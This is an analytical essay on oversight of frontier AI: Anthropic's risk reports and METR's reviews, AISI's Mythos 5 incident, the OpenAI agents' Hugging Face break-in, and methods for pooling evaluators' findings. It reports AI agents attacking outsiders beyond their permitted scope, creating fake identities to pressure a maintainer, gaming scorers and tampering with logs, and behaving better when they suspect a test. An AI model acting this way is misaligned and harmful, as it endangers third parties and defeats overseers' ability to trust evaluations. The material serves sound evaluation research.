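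Anthropic sets out its safety rules in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote and can change. It also publishes risk reports, in which it argues how much danger its models pose. It published a trial version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report.

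Anthropic's first full risk report is dated February 2026. The second, which is 186 pages long, came out on August 14, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Both cover automated research, among other dangers. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, each model can help build a better one, and progress may become too fast for people to check.

In February, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in important fields. It rewrote the threshold before the August report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the current version is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace.

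To identify a doubling in the pace of progress, Anthropic must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Progress must also seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues. Either an observed or an expected doubling can meet the threshold.

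Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons at about the same time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people planning an attack, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might significantly help attackers but did not meet the new threshold, so the rewording may have determined whether the threshold was crossed. Anthropic made its own threshold harder to reach, whereas the regulator in the amfepramone case made its standard stricter without new data.

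### METR's review of the February report

METR received supporting documents for the February report on March 6 and sent Anthropic its finished review on April 27. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why it thought the report did not adequately support its own conclusion that the risk was very low.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even honest answers could not show that the risk was very low.

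Five employees initially answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

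The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. At the top, Anthropic told staff that it would use the results to rule a higher safety level in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its trials on programmers.

The argument had other flaws that a better survey would not have fixed. Progress might speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields without arguing that AI would automate AI research first.

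METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on public sale for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Without such evidence, METR said, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Its ratings show where the argument failed:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
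|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in important fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but not the inference between them. This matters because a developer will probably use the same kind of argument for its next model. A survey that can't distinguish a 40% risk from a negligible one would give the same reassuring result for a dangerous model, and the developer would not have months of public use to check that result against.

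Anthropic answered mostly by giving METR more information: details of how staff used the model, results from its monitoring of the pace of progress, and examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6. METR counted this as meaningful evidence of lower risk, though not enough by itself. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the report by stating that one person had not answered directly and by calling the software improvements "modest". METR wrote an updated review that dropped the two criticisms these corrections addressed and kept the rest, including the verdict that the report did not support its conclusion. It recommended reading the original review, which judged the report as METR had received it.

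### The October review: misalignment

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, including that its models probably can't do much in secret, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it had.

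Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. They called their work relatively lightweight and changed no conclusions after Anthropic read it. Reviewers who have only a company's own report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they are unlikely to find evidence that the company left out.

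This kind of argument depends on the assumption that its safeguards fail independently. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being very good at acting in secret, a 10% chance of hidden misalignment and a 10% chance of getting past safeguards. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But a model that is good at acting in secret is also better at hiding its aims and avoiding monitors. If that skill raises each of the other two chances to 50%, the chance of all three becomes 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that the model may be better at acting in secret, or more aware of being evaluated, than Anthropic believes.

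### The November review: just under two

METR published two documents on November 5. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15, the last day the August report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other document assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing in October.

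In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

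METR did not conclude that Anthropic was wrong. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. They could lean that way and still take the possibility seriously, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the true factor follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the distribution is centred on 1.97, there is a 46% chance that the factor is above 2. If it is centred on 1.8, to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high, the chance is 25%. In both cases, the models probably had not crossed the threshold, but they may well have.

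Much therefore depends on how sure a developer must be before an early warning counts. By the decision formula for restricting drugs, Anthropic would not need to be very sure, because a false alarm would lead to some extra monitoring and testing, while a missed warning could leave it unprepared for a dangerous speed-up. Anthropic could reply that if the threshold takes effect whenever a doubling is plausible, it is really set lower than a doubling.

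The reviews answer three questions that are easy to run together:

| Review | Is the risk as low as Anthropic says? | Does the published argument show it? | Has the model met the condition in the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research | Yes | No | No |
| October: misalignment | Yes | METR questioned the methodology | Not at issue |
| November: automated research | Yes | The public version understated the acceleration | Plausibly, though most researchers leaned towards no |

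The findings in the last two columns can be unfavorable to a developer even if the first column doesn't change. A model can meet the condition for an early warning while the risk is still low, because the warning is meant to prompt action before the danger arrives.

### Which baseline, and how much of the speed-up is due to AI

Even with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not reach a clear answer in its October assessment. The company could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa reports. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index and compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 until then:

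| Analysis | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out. The second row better shows how little can be concluded from the data. METR also considered evidence that it could not publish, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

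Whether the threshold was crossed could depend on the choice of baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make its later progress look more impressive than it was. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.18. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Two evaluators could therefore use the same measurements and disagree about whether the pace had nearly doubled or fallen well short of that.

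Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress in 2025 had come from factors other than AI, though it thought its models had since helped to keep the faster trend going. The policy requires AI to be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so people who disagree about the causes may also disagree about whether the threshold was crossed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this doesn't settle the question, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for a training run.

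Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, was less cautious than the colleagues who wrote the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Cotra, after reading the October assessment and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. This doesn't contradict the review, because Cotra was judging a later date and the pace had probably risen since July.

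### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. On November 2, it said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that this model did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. On November 10, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

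This ended the practical dispute without settling whether the models had crossed the threshold in July. METR's findings may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had signalled the change before METR published them. The new position is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

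Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing models. The company plans to record critical development work and use AI to watch for threats from employees and AI systems. It also plans more security research and more systematic tests for misalignment. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that the third version of the policy had abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't provide enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

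### What a referral would have required

Only Anthropic had the authority to decide whether it had met the threshold, though METR could publish its opinion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint members of Anthropic's board, can demand an external review of a risk report, but The Next Web wrote after the August report that the Trust had not used this power.

An EU-style referral would have needed several things that were missing:

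| In an EU drug referral | Between Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|
| A country or the Commission sets the questions | Anthropic wrote the threshold and could drop topics from METR's assessment |
| Every committee member can read the company's answers | METR saw the private report, but other evaluators did not |
| Members vote, and dissenters publish their reasons | METR said which way most researchers leaned, without a count |
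| The Commission or a unanimous group of national regulators decides | Anthropic decided |

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew a planned check midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. A drug company can't withdraw a question from a referral in this way.

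METR had already seen much of what a committee would need. The largest gaps were the lack of a fixed question and of someone with the power to answer it. The question needed to specify the date, the baseline, the method for separating AI's contribution from other causes, and the probability at which the threshold counts as crossed. If Anthropic and its reviewers had agreed on these in July, they would have had much less to argue about given a factor of 1.97.

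Even a simple referral takes about three and a half months, so one that began when Anthropic published its August report would have ended in late November, after the company had changed its position and released another model. To be useful, a procedure would have to start from internal data while the developer was still working on the next model.

### Should the developer decide?

The best case for leaving the decision with Anthropic is that it sees the evidence first. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is months old, so the policy lets the company act on forecasts. Outside reviewers who visit for eleven weeks can't follow those forecasts all year. Secrecy also matters. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details could help competitors go faster. If so, giving a large committee access to the file could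 add to the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. A company might also write looser thresholds if outsiders could enforce them.

The case against rests largely on what Anthropic did in August, when it told the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace but told METR that it might have. Both statements were defensible, but the public one left out the most important doubt, and people outside the company learned of that doubt only because METR had read the private version. Anthropic has also admitted that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. An outside body might have missed it too, but would have had no commercial reason to prefer the reassuring answer.

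Anthropic's decision in November counts in its favour, because it declared the threshold met just days after METR reported that most researchers on both sides doubted the models had crossed it by July. But the declaration did not require Anthropic to delay a model or stop training one, so it is weak evidence of how the company would interpret an ambiguous threshold if a pause depended on the answer.

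## Claude Mythos 5: conflicting explanations of a model's behaviour

In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed the month before, attacked real people and organisations while AISI was testing it. AISI and Anthropic agree on what the model did. They have found it harder to explain why, and to tell whether later models have really improved. Their investigations concern propensity (what a model tends to do), which is harder to measure than the hacking ability at issue with Claude Mythos Preview.

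### Nineteen actions in ten runs

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, and in each run an AI agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Staff stopped the test and reviewed all 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, says that in ten of them an agent had acted on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the exercise.

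In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

The agents did not have to escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its permitted scope. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the agent had correct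 instructions.

AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of its 43 runs, which fits AISI's total of ten. Runs are a better basis for a rate than actions, since most of the 19 actions belonged to one long attack. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives these intervals:

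| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The interval in the last row is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that runs don't affect one another, and some did. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The 8.2% also depends on the mix of models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the percentage would have been higher without any change in how the models behaved.

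These intervals estimate what would happen if AISI repeated this test many times with the same hard task, open internet access and no filters. They don't describe ordinary use, because few customers ask a model to break into a network, and the models customers use have the filters on. A thousand more runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make them more relevant to ordinary use.

### What the model believed

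On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, and in August it found a fourth. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. This false information might have led Anthropic's models to doubt that the internet was real, whereas AISI had opened internet access on purpose.

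In the most serious of the four, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their chains of thought that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It instead attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion let the task continue.

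Anthropic had changed its view because of new experiments. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the system to be real for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran a decision point with stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them. The model abandoned its original plan only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

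AISI reached a similar view of its own incident in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which researchers edited the model's notes and restarted it in the middle of its attack. When 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

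These experiments are good evidence that the model's conclusions depended more on what the task needed than on the facts, but weaker evidence that it knew those conclusions were wrong and lied to its operators. Anthropic looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal workings and found only faint signs, which it called inconclusive. It is much clearer that the model deceived the maintainer, conduct Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

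AISI and Anthropic each had a reason to prefer a different explanation. AISI had chosen settings that helped make the attack possible, so a fault in the model was less embarrassing for it, while a fault in the test was less embarrassing for Anthropic. Anthropic's later explanation is more credible because Anthropic gave up the one that suited it. METR, which has no model or test at stake here, is to review both sets of transcripts.

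### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Investigators also had to infer a motive from transcripts after the break-in at Hugging Face that July. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws, and were supposed to be isolated from one another. But some 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board, and 700 joined the break-in, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The information they obtained helped them cheat, so an obvious explanation is that they broke in to steal the answers.

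METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. The contractor's summary in that report (Greenblatt, 2026) helps to show why theft is the weaker explanation. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Since they already had a working cheat, they had little need for the answers and still needed to find out what the scorer would reject.

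This conclusion depends on records that are not fully reliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's records and studied a period that OpenAI had defined, so their account isn't wholly independent of the company's. However, METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report noted otherwise.

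The motive matters because it affects the remedy. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better. If they were trying to satisfy the scorer, the problem may lie in training that rewards high scores however a model gets them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that makes this plausible. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to get a better score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that OpenAI's agents received such training.

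### The same model at 0.3% and 30%

AISI and Anthropic both went on to measure how often other models would do what Mythos 5 had done. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope and counted severely harmful actions. Three models appear in both sets of results:

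| Model | AISI's exercises | Anthropic's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but their figures for Mythos 5.1 differ about a hundredfold. This is probably partly because a model in Anthropic's exercise could only give up or break the rules, and partly because the two evaluators counted different things. Someone who read only AISI's figure would think the problem was almost solved, while Anthropic described its own figure as concerning.

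Small changes to the situation also have large effects on behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's 100 exercises, yet it often continued the original attack when AISI restarted it halfway through. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of runs if it came just before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Evaluators can therefore compare their figures only if they first agree on the situation.

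Even within one situation, the better models misbehave too rarely for evaluators to measure the rate well. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs of AISI's exercises. If the runs were independent, a model that delivered malicious code 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result. At that rate, it would deliver malicious code about 100 times in 10,000 such tasks.

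### Better training, or better at spotting a test?

In its September assessment, Anthropic hypothesized that changes in training had made its newer models reason in a less biased way. In October, it again suggested that training might explain their better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues did not confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

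This is a narrower disagreement than it may seem, since AISI did not claim that evaluation awareness had caused the improvement. It said that its results could not separate the two causes. A simple model shows why. Let *w* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, and suppose that it never attacks in those runs. If it attacks in a share *u* of the remaining runs, the test will show an attack rate of

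(1 − *w*)*u*.

Mythos 5.1's result of 0.3% is compatible with very different values of *w* and *u*:

| Explanation | Recognises the test (*w*) | Attacks when it doesn't (*u*) | Rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Some of each | 90% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Awareness alone | 99.5% | 60% | 0.3% |

The values of *w* and *u* are invented, except for 60%, which is Mythos 5's rate in the same exercises. AISI would see the same result in all three cases. In a real task that the model took to be real, its attack rate would be *u*, which differs 200-fold between the top and bottom rows.

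Awareness alone could explain the behaviour only if the model recognised almost every test. If it missed one test in 50, its attack rate would already be 1.2%. A mix of the two explanations seems more likely. Researchers can't measure awareness just by counting the runs in which a model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea unprompted.

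Anthropic has some direct evidence for the training explanation. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on an evaluation it had not trained on. But the extra training might have made the model better at recognising tests, including that evaluation. Anthropic also found no single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

Another kind of awareness has the opposite effect on the results. A model that thinks its surroundings aren't real may attack because it expects no harm. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, and in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether to treat that 32% as a warning or as the behaviour of a model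 that knew it could hurt nobody.

AISI recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking real people. Models also sometimes suspect a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. It is still hard to judge how much to trust good behaviour by a model that may have noticed the test.

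### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by making the same exercise more realistic in stages, so that the model becomes less able to recognise it as a test. The attack rate should stay low if training explains the improvement, and rise if awareness of the test explains it. The researchers would need to keep the difficulty and the opportunities for attack constant, because both also affect the rate.

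Anthropic could also train two copies of one model and give only one the extra alignment exercises. Evaluators would then measure how often each copy attacks and how often it recognises a test. If the extra training reduced attacks without making the model better at recognising tests, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's explanation. AISI can't run this experiment alone because it lacks detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models.

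Observing the model on real work would provide the clearest evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the earlier model's most worrying behaviour came to light only when Anthropic monitored its internal use. A few comparable tasks would be enough to test the extreme explanations. In 20 independent tasks that a model took to be real, an attack rate of 60% would almost certainly produce at least one attack, while a rate of 0.3% would produce none about 94% of the time.

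Such tasks are dangerous if the model can reach real people, so evaluators would have to block each harmful action before it took effect. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But after the summer's attacks, it asked outside evaluators to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and AISI tightened its own controls. These precautions protect outsiders but may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

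## Combining the results of several evaluators

Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in 0.3% of runs in AISI's hacking exercises and about 30% in Anthropic's. The average is about 15%, which matches neither exercise. Evaluators need better methods than averaging, and the right method depends on whether the results concern a capability, a propensity or an overall verdict of danger.

### Capabilities, propensities and verdicts

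One verified success is enough to show that a model has a capability. A failure doesn't show that the capability is absent, because a model that can break into a network may still fail if it has poor tools or too few attempts. If four evaluators fail to get the hypothetical model Larch to break into a hospital's network and a fifth succeeds, Larch can do it. The four failures still help show how much effort an attacker would need.

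*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from 2025, describes cases in which a model's score depended on how it was tested. Meta used poor elicitation on some hacking tests, and when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Averaging those two scores would have understated what Meta's model could do by almost half. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company allowed for several attempts instead of one.

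Someone has to check the success, because a model may have found the answers in a hidden file or guessed them. Relying on the best result also works poorly for noisy scores. In the earlier example of Larch's danger score, the highest of ten honest scores would average about 68 when the true score is 60, which is as misleading as the lowest. Using the best result makes sense only for events that other people can confirm, such as a break-in recorded in a saved transcript.

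A propensity is a rate, so evaluators can average it, but the weights should reflect how often each situation occurs in real use. Suppose 99% of a model's real tasks resemble AISI's exercises and 1% resemble Anthropic's. The expected rate of harmful actions is then 0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.6%. If 10% of the tasks resemble Anthropic's, the rate is about 3.3%. The disagreement is then about how customers use the model, which developers can observe.

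Counting verdicts can mislead, because each verdict combines an evaluator's probability of danger with a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose one evaluator puts the probability that Larch is dangerous at 15% and would act above 10%, while another puts it at 30% and would act above 50%. The first reports "dangerous" and the second reports "not dangerous", even though the second thinks danger is twice as likely. If both report probabilities instead, a decision-maker can pool them and apply one threshold, such as *B* / (*B* + *L*).

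### Two evaluators of unequal skill

A majority vote also gives every evaluator equal weight, regardless of skill. Suppose that, before any tests, Larch has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Evaluators A and B each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models as dangerous. A detects 90% of dangerous models, and B detects 50%. By Bayes' theorem, each report multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that report for a dangerous model divided by its probability for a harmless one.

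If A reports danger, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. If B reports no danger, it is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and end at 0.25 × 18 × 0.53, or about 2.4, which is a probability of about 70%. The other combinations work in the same way:

| A reports danger | B reports danger | Probability that Larch is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 21% |
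| No | No | 1.4% |

The vote is tied in both middle rows. But A rarely misses a dangerous model, so a clean report from A almost cancels B's warning and leaves the probability close to where it started. B misses half of all dangerous models, so a clean report from B cancels much less of A's warning.

AI evaluators rarely know their own detection rates. Organisers could estimate them by secretly training faults into some models and counting how many each evaluator finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

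### When evaluators share their mistakes

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose A clears Larch, which lowers the probability of danger to 2.6%, and a second evaluator with the same detection and false-alarm rates also clears it. If their errors are independent, the probability falls to 0.3%. If both used the prompts the developer recommended, and would always miss the same abilities, the second report leaves the probability at 2.6%. For a danger with a threshold of 1%, the decision depends on which assumption is right.

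When evaluators report scores, a simple formula shows how much shared error costs. If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* evaluators are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two. A team with its own method may therefore add more than several that run the same benchmark.

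### Averaging probabilities

The simplest way to combine probabilities is the linear pool, a weighted average:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂.

The logarithmic pool instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

pooled odds = (odds₁)^*w*₁ × (odds₂)^*w*₂.

In both formulas the weights add up to 1. Suppose one expert puts the probability of danger at 0.01 and another at 0.5, with equal weights. The linear pool gives 0.255. Their odds are 1/99 and 1, so the logarithmic pool gives odds of about 0.1, or a probability of about 0.09. If a rule requires safeguards when the probability exceeds 0.1, only the linear pool triggers it.

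The linear pool suits a decision-maker who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. It also preserves a strong warning, since the pooled probability is at least 0.5 if an expert with half the weight is certain of danger. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to an expert who gives danger a very low probability. If an expert gives a probability of exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero, so organisers should not allow that answer.

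The logarithmic pool is more consistent than the linear pool when new evidence arrives. Suppose both experts see a test result that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous. The linear pool gives 0.50 if they update their own estimates before pooling, but 0.77 if they pool first and then update the pooled estimate. The logarithmic pool gives 0.50 in either order.

Neither pool can produce a probability outside the range of the experts' estimates, even when the evidence supports one. If two experts each start at 50% and independent evidence moves each to 70%, the combined evidence supports about 84%, but both pools return 70%. Some forecasters therefore push a pooled probability further from 50%. This is risky if the experts relied on the same evidence.

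### Averaging rates from different settings

Random-effects meta-analysis, a standard method in medicine, averages results while allowing the true rate to vary between settings. It gives each result a weight of

1 / (*v* + *τ*²),

where *v* is the square of the result's standard error and *τ*² is the variance of the true rates between settings. Suppose three evaluators measure how often Larch deletes files without permission:

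| Workplace | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 2% | 0.5 points |
| Hospital | 6% | 1.5 points |
| Bank | 10% | 2 points |

If the evaluators assume the same true rate everywhere, *τ*² is zero and the law firm's result gets 85% of the weight because it is the most precise. The pooled rate is 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 3.7%. The hospital and bank results are inconsistent with such a narrow interval. A standard estimate of *τ* is 3.8 percentage points, which makes the weights nearly equal. The pooled rate becomes 5.7%, with an interval of 1.1% to 10.3%.

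The wider interval is more realistic, but three settings are too few to estimate *τ* well. The pooled rate is an average over workplaces, so a bank that wants to use Larch should give more weight to the result from the bank setting.

### Scoring experts and letting them confer

Roger Cooke's method tests experts to decide how much weight each one gets. Each expert answers questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside a good expert's ranges. An expert with eight outside gets little or no weight. Among the other experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

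The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, relies on discussion instead. Experts give estimates anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or senior expert to dominate and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

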